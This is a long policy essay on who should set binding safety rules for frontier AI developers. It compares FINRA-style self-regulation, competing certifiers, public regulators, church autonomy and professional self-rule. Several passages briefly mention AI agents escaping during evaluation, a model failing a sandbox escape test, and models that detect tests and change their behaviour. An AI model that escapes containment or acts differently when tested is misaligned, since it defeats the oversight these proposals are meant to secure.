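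Needing government approval could slow the SRO down. In April Thomas expected updates to benchmarks and testing protocols to take effect at once, subject to later suspension, as minor FINRA rules do. In July he wrote that no new SRO rule could take effect without government approval, because of constitutional limits on giving public power to private bodies. If a new version of a test counts as a new rule, the SRO would lose some of the speed that is supposed to justify it.

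Enforcement staff, separate from the people who design the tests, would audit everything from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Models used only internally would also have to pass the tests, which matters because the agents that escaped at OpenAI were still under evaluation. The SRO would impose the lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and leave major violations mostly to the supervisor, which could suspend a model or impose a large fine. Thomas also expects members to want their rivals inspected, which is plausible when only one company would fail a test but much less so when every company would.

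The money would come from a charge on companies that sell computing power, who would pass it on to their customers. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum, so that nobody could underfund the SRO or let it grow without limit. Thomas thinks a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, far more than a civil service salary. The charge would give any single developer less financial leverage over the SRO than a membership fee would. But it would not make the SRO financially independent of the industry, since Google both sells computing power and builds frontier models.

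Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but could not vote or sit on the board. Thomas reasons that they could not get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company help write American rules. Cloud companies could offer a foreign model only after the SRO had certified the American version. A determined individual could still use an uncertified model from home, so the rule would restrict businesses more effectively than individuals.

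Open-weight models are harder to supervise, because a developer who has already published the weights has little reason to cooperate. Thomas would have the supervisor test these models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. Anyone deploying one would have to declare that they had not retrained it to weaken its safeguards. Thomas would give companies that deploy open-weight models no part in the SRO, whereas Hassabis would put open-source representatives on the board. Hassabis's plan is better on this point, because the supervisor's rules could decide what open-source developers may publish. Developers who let anyone inspect their work are also useful critics of a test written by companies that work in secret.

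### The failed model on appeal

If Congress had adopted Thomas's design before the model in the imagined case failed its sandbox test, the test would be a rule approved by the supervisor and backed by the force of federal law. The developer could not release the model or even keep using it internally. It also could not resign from the association and release the model the next day, as it could under the pluralist theory.

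The developer says the test is badly designed. Enforcement staff would first try to settle the matter, perhaps by rerunning the test or agreeing on extra safeguards. If that failed, there would be a formal hearing, and the loser could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor, and then to a federal court. The developer would get a hearing from people who did not write the test, which none of the earlier positions guarantees. It would also lose money while it waited, and Thomas gives no time limit for appeals. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that Congress should set deadlines for the agency's review and decide whether a developer may deploy a model under interim safeguards during an appeal.

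If the developer released the model anyway, the supervisor could suspend it and impose a substantial fine. This would help somewhat if the model ran on the company's own servers, but very little if the company had published the weights.

The government department that wants the model would have no special right to it under Thomas's rules, because he makes no exception for public customers. But it could put pressure on the supervisor, which belongs to the same administration. Google's plan offers an easier route, because the FARO would leave in place the programmes that give national security agencies early access to models with advanced cyber abilities. A department looking for weaknesses in public networks might qualify, and could then use the model while everyone else was barred from it.

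### Several certifiers instead of one

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, also proposes private regulators under public supervision, but would have several of them compete. The government would set the results it wanted, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete by finding cheaper or better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any whose clients missed the target.

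Thomas doubts that the government could stay out of the details. To check whether a private regulator's results were valid, officials would have to run their own tests, repeating much of the regulator's work. The problem is worse for catastrophes, because a regulator with poor methods may have a perfect record until the first disaster. Outcomes are a better guide to a regulator's quality when failures are frequent and small.

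In 2025 Dean Ball proposed a voluntary scheme in which private bodies licensed by the government would certify AI developers. People harmed by a customer's misuse of a certified developer's model could not sue the developer unless it had behaved recklessly or dishonestly. If the government revoked a certifier's licence for negligence, all the developers it had certified could lose this protection. Ball hoped that developers would therefore avoid lax certifiers. Thomas replies that this peer pressure would be weak in a body with few members.

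Ball's bargain has another difficulty. Thomas argues that companies do not worry enough about being sued over a catastrophe, because they would go bankrupt long before they had paid for it. If so, protection from such lawsuits is not much of a reward. Companies would have more reason to join for protection over harms they could afford to pay for than over the disasters that frontier safety rules are mainly meant to prevent.

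California has begun a version of this experiment with SB 813, which became law in September 2026 after considerable changes. The bill introduced in 2025 would have let the state's attorney general designate private certifiers, whose approval would have given a developer a defence against certain claims for injury or damage. In the version Thomas described in April, a state commission would instead license "independent verification organisations", though a company they verified could still get liability benefits. He complained that it was voluntary and gave AI companies no direct role in setting standards, though others would see the companies' lack of a direct role as a virtue. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that California will soon start designating and overseeing organisations that verify AI risks. AB 1405, which became law in the same month as SB 813, began as a bill to register AI auditors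 with the state and let people report their misconduct.

Who chooses the certifier matters more than how many certifiers there are. If developers choose, they have a reason to look for one that is just strict enough to keep its licence. A single compulsory SRO removes that choice, but if it gets a test wrong, every developer relies on the same mistake. A supervisor could instead assign certifiers to developers at random. This would keep a variety of methods without letting companies pick the most lenient certifier, though it would weaken the competition that Hadfield and Clark wanted.

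### Objections to the design

The Cato Institute argues that self-regulatory organizations seldom stay independent for long. In 1934, Congress left the stock exchanges largely in charge of themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said the government would keep a loaded shotgun behind the door and hope never to use it. The exchanges did not always meet the public's needs, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over their rules and penalties. An AI body that could keep a product worth billions of dollars off the market would face the same demands for government control, which would bring the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

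Cato would therefore split the job among several private bodies, each under an agency that already knows the subject. One body might deal with cyber risks and another with biological ones, while decisions to punish a developer or block a model would stay with the government or wait for its review. This would make each body less powerful and probably more expert. But it is unclear which body would run a sandbox test. An escape attempt may involve hacking without being mainly a cybersecurity problem, and no federal department has long experience with AI systems that try to escape. Cato would leave minimum standards to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, which would presumably have to handle these tests too.

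Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, accept that a FINRA-style body could work but think the published plans leave too much open. They compare industry funding to banks paying credit-rating agencies to rate their products before the 2008 financial crisis. They would let developers pay for shared testing equipment, but not for defining "safe". Thomas's charge on computing power only partly addresses this concern, because the money still comes from the industry.

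They also point out that FINRA has never had to guard anything like the secrets an AI body would hold. The AI body would have access to every leading company's unreleased models, which would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Security clearances, which Google and Thomas both expect some staff to have, would reduce this risk but not remove it. The body might also learn things it could not publish, and outsiders would then have to trust a result they could not check.

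A compulsory SRO could demand access to models, which companies now grant release by release under confidentiality agreements. Using that access well would be harder. As Nguyen and colleagues observe, there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and a certificate describes a model on the day of the test, although the system may change afterwards. Hassabis's plan to update the tests every few months would help with outdated benchmarks, but an SRO could still require models to pass bad tests.

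Another complaint is that the plans copy FINRA without the laws it enforces. Ramzanali and Lenhart stress that FINRA enforces nearly a century of federal securities law, as well as rules written by the industry. An AI SRO would have no comparable law to enforce. This is a good reason for Congress to specify in the statute what harm the SRO must prevent and how much risk is too much, but not to delay creating the SRO until Congress has passed as many laws on AI as on securities.

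Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same advantages as an SRO, including high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures. He replies that Congress has never done so, although it has repeatedly given them to SROs. His argument rests on Congress's political habits, which a serious enough accident might change.

### Borrowed authority

Political pluralists object to this arrangement however well it is designed, because the SRO's power to bind developers comes from Congress, which could repeal the statute. The arrangement applies the concession theory, which Figgis attacked as an account of legal personality, to rules. When the founders of the Free Church of Scotland left the established Church, they lost their buildings and salaries but remained a church. An SRO that lost its statute would keep only the authority its members still chose to respect.

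The objection also has practical consequences. The supervisor would approve the SRO's rules and budget and hear appeals against its decisions, so the SRO would struggle to defend a safety norm that the government disliked. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons because the limit was its own. If the limit had been an SRO rule, the supervisor could have refused to approve it.

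Defenders of supervised self-regulation reply that this is as it should be. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, in the Washington Examiner, argues that government review keeps private expertise "from becoming private government". Unlike the pluralists' voluntary association, an SRO gives up the final say in return for power over developers who would never have joined by choice. That is probably a good exchange for a rule that mainly protects outsiders.

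Thomas also replies that a private board may now be more independent of politics than a federal agency. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of agencies that Congress meant to be independent. He could not dismiss an SRO's governors, because they would belong to a private non-profit body and only their own board could remove them. If they served staggered terms of more than four years, no president could replace them all in a single term.

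Recent events at CAISI, which Thomas wants to turn into the supervisor, support his worry. In July its director resigned after about three months. According to Kahn, the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. But these events also count against Thomas's plan, because a president who controls the supervisor can have it veto new independent governors, reject the SRO's rules and overturn its decisions on appeal. The private board would be better protected from orders to act than from having its actions blocked.

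That protection still has some value in the case of the failed model. The supervisor could side with the department and allow the release, but only on appeal and against a recorded finding. It could not dismiss the governors who had voted to hold the model back. They could keep telling the public that the model had failed, unless Congress had accepted Google's suggestion that audit reports stay confidential.

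## Position five: only public authority should bind AI developers

People who hold the fifth position want legislatures, public regulators and courts to make and enforce every safety rule that binds developers. If an industry body can bind outsiders only with power that Congress gives it, Congress could instead keep that power and use it directly. Companies could still advise the government or hold themselves to stricter rules, but no company or association could decide for everyone else how much danger is acceptable.

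Thomas Hobbes held an early and extreme version of this view. In *Leviathan* (1651), written during England's civil wars, he accepted that subjects could form companies and other bodies, but said that only a commonwealth is independent and that the sovereign sets the limits of every lesser body's power. He compared a great number of corporations inside a state to "worms in the entrails of a natural man". He was especially wary of merchants' trading companies, which he thought existed for each investor's gain and not for any common benefit.

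Hobbes's argument from the fear of civil war would justify a government in doing whatever it liked with AI, so it is a poor basis for public control in a democracy. Three other arguments are better, and all of them depend on the government being accountable to the people it governs.

### A say for those who bear the risk

People who bear a risk should have an equal say in the rules about it. An association of developers gives no say to the outsiders its safety rules mainly protect, whereas a democratic legislature gives a vote to at least those who live within its borders. The legislature, or someone it has authorised, should therefore decide how much risk to accept.

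The political scientists Erman and Furendal make this argument about international rules in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*. They distinguish "democratic agents", whom people have authorised to decide on their behalf, from "agents of democracy", who only strengthen values such as transparency and accountability. A developer that publishes its test results and invites criticism could be an agent of democracy, but it would still represent only itself. Developers also have "epistemic authority", which means that others trust their judgment about what counts as knowledge of AI. That trust is a reason to listen to developers, but it doesn't give them a right to decide.

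This argument is much stronger against a self-appointed association than against a self-regulatory organisation backed by statute. Erman and Furendal accept that authorisation can be indirect. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for instance, monitors compliance with humanitarian law under a mandate that states gave it in the Geneva Conventions. Erman and Furendal add that states usually delegate such work to bodies with a moral mission, not to companies. But that practice doesn't prove that a legislature could never authorise an industry body.

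The principle also needs a limit, since nearly every decision affects somebody. A bad review can ruin a restaurant, but the owner has no right to vote on what the critic writes. People at risk have the strongest claim to a say when the harm is grave and they cannot avoid it, as with a cyberattack on a hospital.

### Power that outsiders cannot contest

The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), imagined a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. Pettit argued that the slave is still unfree because the master could interfere tomorrow and the slave could not stop him. He called this domination, which depends on the power one person has over another, however well they use it. The same argument can be applied to AI developers.

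1. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's life and the other has no control over how it does so.
2. A developer that alone decides whether to release a dangerous model has this kind of power over the people an accident would harm.
3. A good safety policy doesn't remove the power if the developer can rewrite the policy.
4. People can control the power only if they can challenge decisions before someone who is able to overrule the developer.
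5. Only public institutions can guarantee them that.

The promise on safeguards that Anthropic dropped in 2026 illustrates the third premise, because nobody outside the company could insist on it.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, included non-domination among six tests of legitimate authority. The other five are whether decisions come with reasons that the people bound by them could accept, whether an independent body can hold the decision-makers to account, whether outsiders can correct or halt a system, whether authority sits at the right level, and whether the arrangement would withstand a failure. He rated six arrangements on each test as strong, adequate, strained or failing. The voluntary commitments of frontier developers did worst, with ratings of failing on reasons, accountability, non-domination and resilience, and strained on the other two. The US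 Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can recall a medical device that uses AI, was rated strong on accountability and correction.

Rost devised the framework and was the only person to apply it, and he warns that another analyst could disagree about borderline ratings. He also cannot tell whether the commitments scored badly because they are voluntary or because the models are so capable. Compulsory rules would help with the first problem, but a public regulator would also struggle with the second, since some models can detect a test and change their behaviour.

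His ratings also cast some doubt on the fifth premise. He rated none of the six arrangements strong on non-domination. He rated the FDA adequate but the EU's AI Act only strained, partly because campaign groups cannot get the documents they would need to audit high-risk systems. Public control can leave people nearly as powerless as private control if they have no practical way to use it. A private association could let outsiders bring complaints to an independent panel, which would be better than nothing. But if the association could abolish the panel whenever it lost a case, outsiders would be like the slave with the kind master, so some law would have to protect the panel.

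### Whom the rule-makers serve

Even a private rule-maker with good intentions tends to serve its members, because they choose it, fund it and can leave it. Strict safety rules cause members delays and lost sales, while much of the harm from lax rules falls on outsiders. Over time, private rules will probably favour the members.

The American political scientist Grant McConnell gave a broader account of this problem in *Private Power and American Democracy* (1966). He thought a few leaders could easily dominate a small, uniform group, and that interests outside the group went unheard. A large and varied constituency is harder to dominate because rival interests check one another. One of his examples was grazing on federal land. After 1934, ranchers with grazing permits elected boards to advise the responsible agency, which usually followed their advice about who should get a permit. When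 Congress cut the agency's budget in 1946, the boards helped pay its staff for a time.

But the captured body in that story was a government agency, so making a regulator public does not keep it independent. Companies can also try to write the government's rules themselves. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared privately with lawmakers. It would have overridden state laws on disclosure and incident reports, let companies pay the evaluators who check their models, and made it very hard to block a dangerous one. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

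McConnell's remedy was to give public bodies a wider constituency. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency to handle safety testing, competition and data protection. They propose it for other reasons, but it would hear regularly from smaller competitors and consumers as well as from a handful of frontier developers with large legal departments. It would also take longer to set up than an agency that only tested models.

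A broad agency might also be quicker to notice when a safety rule mainly protects large companies. In *Fear Itself*, Wilkins (2026), who is president of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, warns that companies can use "safety" as a moat against competitors. Her colleague Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, also worries about locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors. But in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) would accept self-regulation as "a small part of a broader regulatory framework", which puts him close to position four. Someone who agrees with him could support an industry body that enforced public law, but not one that Congress had set up to avoid writing such law.

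Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, is more hostile to FINRA. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote its view that there is "little evidence" FINRA can adequately police brokers, even with a federal agency backing it.

### What private bodies could still do

A government can take advice from developers without being bound by it. It can hire a private laboratory to run a sandbox test, as long as a public official decides how to act on the result. Companies can also go beyond the legal minimum. Anthropic, for example, could still refuse to sell its models for fully autonomous weapons, because its refusal would not bind other companies.

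Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law in 2026 and requires private auditors to check whether large AI developers meet their legal duties. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally, and update it every year, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, each company must also hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the company is meeting its obligations under the Act and whether its internal controls work. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

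The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of each report within 30 days (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the auditor can see unredacted versions of documents that the public sees only in redacted form. Another firm, DLA Piper (2026), adds that the developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

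This is a good division of labour for checking whether a company has done what it said. The auditor needs no authority of its own, because the legislature imposes the duty. But the developer still writes the framework, as it would under Google's plan, so Illinois does not decide how safe the models must be. A strict supporter of public authority would want a public body to set that standard. The developer also chooses its auditor. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license and oversee the auditors, which would make it harder for a developer to hire a careless one.

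### Is the state fit for the job?

Critics of public control often begin by arguing that government lacks the necessary expertise. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging the companies' remedies. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* goes further and claims that nobody in government can or should try to work out the rules.

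Whether officials can do it depends partly on whom they hire. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models, published its findings and released its testing software. Its main weakness, in Rost's account, is that it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model or to stop a release it considers unsafe. The institute's work gives some reason to think a government can acquire the knowledge, though much of what it has learned depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation. Whether officials should decide is a separate question. If they know too little, they can get advice, as ministers do about vaccines, without letting the manufacturers decide.

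Speed is harder to fix. The Washington Examiner points out that frontier AI develops faster than federal rules can be written, and a public agency that must consult widely before changing a test will often be late. The FDA has a partial solution. It can agree in advance with a manufacturer on changes to an AI device, and only changes outside that plan need a new review. An AI regulator could treat routine model updates this way, and a statute could let it impose a short emergency halt before a full hearing. But most devices the FDA handles are narrow systems that its reviewers can still assess. Rost also reports that the FDA has lost about 15% of its workforce, and a regulator without enough staff will be slow whatever its procedures.

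A government may also misuse AI itself, and a regulator with power over every frontier model could help it do so. Pettit thought states could dominate people just as private parties do, and his answer was to make public power contestable through courts, dispersed powers and elections. For AI, that would mean separating the regulator from the departments that buy models and applying its rules to those departments too. The former competition regulator Lina Khan also wants public control, but in *Slippery slop* she admits that it would rely on an American executive branch that has become openly corrupt and a Congress distorted by money. She would repair the government rather than hand its work to the companies. That is a sensible long-term aim, but repairs could take many years, and the models are already here. In the meantime, a company's freedom to refuse the government as a customer is a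 valuable protection, and a statute that gave a regulator new powers should preserve it.

Elections can change policy too. The article *Governing AI Without Agencies* notes that executive policy on AI varies between administrations, and expects industry self-regulation to become a main form of American AI governance in the near term. In January 2025, an executive order revoked federal safety requirements set by the previous administration. Statutes are harder to undo than orders, and state laws such as Illinois's can survive a change of president unless Congress overrides them. Private rules are not obviously more stable, as Anthropic's abandoned promise suggests. Voters at least get a chance to undo a democratic reversal at the next election, though this will not reassure anyone who thinks a mistake could be irreversible.

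People in other countries pose the deepest problem, because they share the risk but have no vote. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so an American law on frontier models leaves out nearly everyone it concerns, if the principle is that those who bear a risk should have a say. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that taking this principle seriously means almost everybody in the world should have a vote on almost everything. Erman and Furendal admit that global institutions have a democratic deficit, since citizens find it hard to follow or influence decisions made far from their daily lives.

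A private association of mostly American companies would be no more representative, so this objection does little to support self-governance. It does weaken any claim that one state's approval should decide the matter for the world. Other governments can regulate the models sold in their own territory, as the EU does, and a treaty could give them a say in testing before release. Proposals for such a treaty usually follow the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can count centrifuges and look for traces of nuclear material. Rost notes that an AI evaluation can find a dangerous ability but cannot prove that a model lacks one. International AI inspectors would therefore have less certain evidence than nuclear inspectors do, even if every government let them in.

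### The failed model without a statute

In the imagined case, no statute mentions the sandbox test, so the association cannot forbid the release. It may expel the member or sue over any contract to abide by the test, but neither step settles whether the public should bear the risk. The government department has no right to settle that either. Although it is a public body, the legislature never authorised it to judge the safety of AI models, and it wants to use this one.

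For now, the developer would face only the general law. Khan points out that companies already have a duty not to act negligently or sell defective products, and that state attorneys general can take them to court. A developer that had ignored a failed escape test would have trouble justifying that to a jury. But these cases usually come after the harm, so on this view the legislature needs to act before the next such model is ready.

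If the legislature had already created a regulator, the regulator could order a temporary halt and pay independent testers to repeat the test. The association would supply evidence, and the department could explain why it wants the model and whether it could use the model on an isolated network. Groups representing the people at risk would also have a right to be heard. The regulator would then publish its decision with reasons, and any of these parties could challenge it in court. If the legislature ordered the release instead, the order would bind the association and the regulator, but another country could still keep the model off its own market.

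## How AI developers differ from churches and professions

People who want AI developers to make their own safety rules usually have an older self-governing group in mind. The pluralists were thinking of churches, and Thomas's licence for safety officers resembles a doctor's. Courts and legislatures had particular reasons for letting churches and professions govern themselves, and AI developers have a claim to similar treatment only if those reasons also apply to them.

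### What American courts leave to churches

Figgis wanted courts to accept whatever a church's own governing body had properly decided. The U.S. Supreme Court had adopted roughly this rule in 1872, in *Watson v. Jones*. The Walnut Street Presbyterian Church in Louisville, Kentucky, had split over slavery. In 1865 the General Assembly, the denomination's highest body, told churches to admit southerners who believed slavery was a divine institution only after they repented. The local presbytery called the Assembly's recent teaching heretical. By the majority's count, about 115 members of the congregation stayed with the Assembly and about 30 left it, and both groups claimed the building. Kentucky's Court of Appeals had studied the Presbyterian constitution for itself, concluded that the Assembly had violated it, and sided with the leaders of the smaller group.

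The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the larger group because the General Assembly had recognised it. The justices held that once a church's highest tribunal has decided a question of faith, discipline or church law, civil courts must accept its decision as final. They gave two main reasons. People who join a church implicitly consent to its government, and this consent would mean little if anyone who lost a dispute could get a secular court to reverse the decision. An appeal would also move the dispute to judges who know less about the church's law than the church's own experts do.

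Judges still had many questions to decide. If the General Assembly tried a member for murder, or ruled on which of two members owned a piece of private land, courts would disregard its decision. Churches could teach any doctrine that did not break the laws of morality and property or infringe personal rights. If a donor had expressly dedicated a building to a particular doctrine, a court would enforce the donor's terms, even if that meant examining the doctrine and overruling nearly the whole congregation. For example, someone who gives a chapel to believers in the Trinity can expect the law to stop Unitarians, who reject the Trinity, from taking it over. The House of Lords enforced such a trust in the Free Church of Scotland case, though an American court following *Watson* would probably have looked for an express dedication in the deeds first.

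The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hosanna–Tabor Evangelical Lutheran Church and School v. E.E.O.C.* (2012) concerned the dismissal of Cheryl Perich, a teacher at a small Lutheran school in Michigan who held the title of commissioned minister. She went on leave in 2004 with what turned out to be narcolepsy. When she tried to return the following February, the school had filled her post. She said she would assert her legal rights, and the congregation dismissed her, partly for threatening to sue. She and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then sued the church for retaliation under disability law.

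The justices unanimously rejected the claim. Under the ministerial exception, a minister cannot use employment discrimination law to make a church take her back or pay damages for dismissing her. The church does not have to show that it had a religious reason. Perich spent only 45 minutes of each working day on religious duties, but the Court refused to decide whether she was a minister by time alone. Later that year a federal appeals court applied the exception to a church pianist.

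The government had argued that churches needed no special rule because freedom of association already protects them, along with trade unions and social clubs. The Court replied that the First Amendment "gives special solicitude to the rights of religious organizations". It also said that an earlier case was different, in which it had let Oregon deny unemployment benefits to two men dismissed for taking the drug peyote in a religious ceremony. That case concerned "outward physical acts", while choosing a minister is an internal decision that affects a church's faith and mission. The Court left open whether employees could sue a church for breach of contract or other civil wrongs.

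AI developers can borrow much more from *Watson* than from *Hosanna-Tabor*. The 1872 ruling rested on consent and expertise rather than the Constitution, and any association with willing members and complicated rules can appeal to both. The expertise in *Watson*, however, was knowledge of Presbyterian law, which Presbyterians had made. An association of developers would similarly be the best judge of what its own sandbox rule means, but it has no special authority on whether a model can escape from a sandbox, because that is a fact about the model.

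### The professional bargain

The medical and legal professions govern themselves under a bargain with the state. The state reserves certain work for members of the profession and lets the profession decide whom to admit, how to train them and whom to expel. In return, the profession guarantees that its members are competent and put the patient or client first. Patients need this guarantee because they often cannot tell, even afterwards, whether an operation was necessary or done well, though other surgeons usually can.

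Britain has taken back much of its professions' self-rule. The General Medical Council (GMC) has kept the register of doctors since 1858, and doctors dominated it for most of that time. In January 2000 a jury convicted Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, of murdering 15 patients, and a public inquiry led by the judge Janet Smith later found that he had killed at least 215. After a court convicted him in 1976 of forging prescriptions to feed his addiction to the painkiller pethidine, the GMC had sent him a warning letter and let him keep practising.

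In her December 2004 report, Smith concluded that the General Medical Council had too often looked after doctors when it should have been protecting patients. She thought one cause was that doctors elected so many of its members. A stricter council might still have missed Shipman, who signed many of his victims' death certificates himself, but Parliament acted on the general weakness the inquiry had exposed. Since 2009 doctors have no longer elected any of the council's members, and half the members are lay people. A separately run tribunal now hears the serious cases. A public body, the Professional Standards Authority, can go to court if it thinks a decision was too lenient to protect the public. Doctors must also show every five years that they are still fit to practise.

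The Legal Services Act 2007 did something similar for lawyers in England and Wales. The Law Society and the Bar Council had both represented and regulated lawyers, and the Act made them hand regulation to separate arms. A new Legal Services Board, with a lay majority, supervises the regulators, and an ombudsman handles clients' complaints about poor service. The Act reserves only a few activities, such as conducting litigation, for qualified people, so anyone may give most kinds of legal advice.

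Doctors and lawyers in Britain still write much of the guidance on good practice and supply the expert evidence in disciplinary cases, but they no longer have sole charge of judging one another. Anyone who wants to organise AI engineers "like doctors" should therefore say whether they mean the doctors of 1976 or today's doctors, who share control of their profession with lay people and a public overseer.

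### Three kinds of developer community

Companies, practitioners and open-source projects each resemble churches and professions in different ways.

| | Churches | Medicine and law | AI companies | AI practitioners | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm of a bad rule? | Mostly members and their children | Mostly patients and clients | Mostly outsiders | Mostly outsiders | Mostly outsiders |
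| Can members leave? | Yes, sometimes at great personal cost | Yes, by giving up the work | Yes, unless customers insist on membership | Yes, and they keep working | Yes, and they can take a copy of the work |
| Do they share an end beyond profit? | Yes | Yes, at least officially | Some state one alongside profit | Many do, but they disagree about it | Often, though it varies by project |
| Is there a clear boundary? | Usually | Yes, a register | Only if a law or contract draws one | No | Only around those who approve changes |
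| Is there a duty to a client? | Pastoral care, not a client relationship | Yes, in law | Mainly what contracts and general law require | Mainly to the employer | Rarely |
| Does expulsion end a career? | For clergy, often | Yes | No | No | No |
| Is the state incompetent or less informed? | Incompetent on doctrine | Less informed | Less informed | Less informed | Less informed, but free to look |

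Companies have the weakest case for self-governance in this comparison, because outsiders bear most of the risk and customers can protect themselves better than patients can. A bank that buys access to a model, for example, can hire experts and negotiate a contract.

The state's ignorance is also only a temporary reason to defer to AI developers, because civil servants can learn about sandbox tests. Training would not qualify them to decide for churches whether God is three persons or one, because the First Amendment bars the government from deciding that question.

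Practitioners look more like a profession. They share training and methods, they move between employers, and many of them care about more than their pay. But no boundary keeps non-members from doing the work, so expulsion from a professional society has little effect on an engineer. The clearest boundary anyone has proposed is Thomas's licence for safety officers, which would work rather like the short list of activities that English law reserves for authorised people.

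Open-source projects have the best claim to govern by consent, because they are so easy to leave. In *Watson*, the Court said that people who leave an independent congregation lose any right to its building. Someone who leaves an open-source project can legally copy all the code and start a rival version, called a fork, the same afternoon. Nobody has to obey a project's maintainers (the people who approve changes to the main copy) for fear of losing what they helped to make. For the same reason, the maintainers can enforce very little. They can reject a change that removes a model's safeguards, but they can't stop anyone from making that change in a fork. Outsiders, including officials, can inspect the published work, so an open-source project has less reason than a secretive company to claim that only insiders understand it.

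### Mittelstadt's four differences

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, many of which closely resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that such principles would not work as well in AI as in medicine, because AI developers lacked four things that medicine has.

1. Common aims and fiduciary duties. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. Doctors owe one to patients, while companies and their employees owe theirs mainly to shareholders.
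2. A professional history and norms. Medicine has spent centuries working out what a good doctor does, and has revised its standards after disasters.
3. Proven methods for turning principles into practice. Ethics committees, licensing boards and peer review have settled enough hard cases to guide a doctor with a new one.
4. Legal and professional accountability. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice suit and lose her licence.

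Mittelstadt acknowledged that hospitals also face financial pressure, but pointed out that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to profit. He also noted that a doctor often sees the results of her decisions quickly, whereas AI developers may never learn how theirs affected people. When something goes wrong, investigators can rarely trace it to one person, because large teams share the work.

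The first difference still holds. Over a thousand employees signed Pacing the Frontier, which suggests that many share the aim of avoiding a catastrophe, but no one can enforce that aim as a duty. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. They do not have to put the public first, whereas doctors must put their patients first.

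AI now has at least a short history of failures. Mittelstadt recalled that the Nuremberg Code of 1947 was a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, and that American research rules followed the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. The escape at OpenAI in July 2026 could similarly lead to new rules for AI and become a case every student learns. It is too early to tell, and change may be slow, since the Tuskegee study continued for 25 years after the Nuremberg Code.

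The lack of proven methods matters less for preventing catastrophes than for the problems Mittelstadt mostly had in mind. He worried about words such as "fairness" and "dignity", which people with different politics interpret differently in good faith. People can agree much more easily on whether a model got out of its sandbox. But engineers still have no settled way to predict from a test how a model will behave after release.

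Accountability has changed most, nearly all of it through legislation. California makes large developers publish safety frameworks, Illinois will make them hire auditors, and the EU can fine them. Mittelstadt thought stronger legal and professional accountability unlikely in the near term, and he was right about professional accountability. The new legal duties fall mainly on companies, which fits his advice that AI ethics should address organisations and business models as well as individual conduct.

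He also recommended licensing developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with those built for the public sector, such as facial recognition for the police. He found it odd that we license professionals but not the people who build systems to replace their judgment. That is a fair point, but licensing alone would solve only part of the problem. He cites a meta-analysis which found that a code of ethics affects behaviour only when an organisation makes it part of its culture and actively enforces it, so a licensing board that never struck anyone off would probably change as little as the codes have.

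### Does the privilege belong to institutions?

The comparison so far depends on churches governing themselves for reasons that other groups might share. Legal scholars disagree about whether they do, and the answer affects whether a company could claim a church's independence even in principle.

In *Churches as First Amendment Institutions*, Horwitz (2009) makes the argument most favorable to developers. He adapts Kuyper's idea of sovereign spheres to American law and argues that churches are one of several kinds of institution whose authority is ultimately equal to the state's. Institutions earn this standing by playing a fundamental part in public discourse. The state still mediates between them and stops them from abusing the individuals under their authority. An AI company could at best use this argument to defend its freedom to decide what its models say, since so many people now get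 their information from chatbots. A test of whether a model breaks into other companies' computers has little to do with public discourse, and most of the people it protects are not under the company's authority.

Richard Garnett, a law professor, also defends institutions, but he thinks religious ones are different. His Law & Liberty essay *Freedom of Religion and the Freedom of the Church* argues that religious communities have rights that do not simply derive from their members' rights. He values "freedom of the church" mainly because independent authorities limit the state and so protect everyone's liberty. That reason would also apply to a strong trade union or newspaper, and perhaps to an AI company that refuses to work on autonomous weapons. But Garnett says churches are not "just like the Boy Scouts", because the Constitution and American tradition single religion out. If he is right,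 an AI company cannot claim the full privilege, however good its mission.

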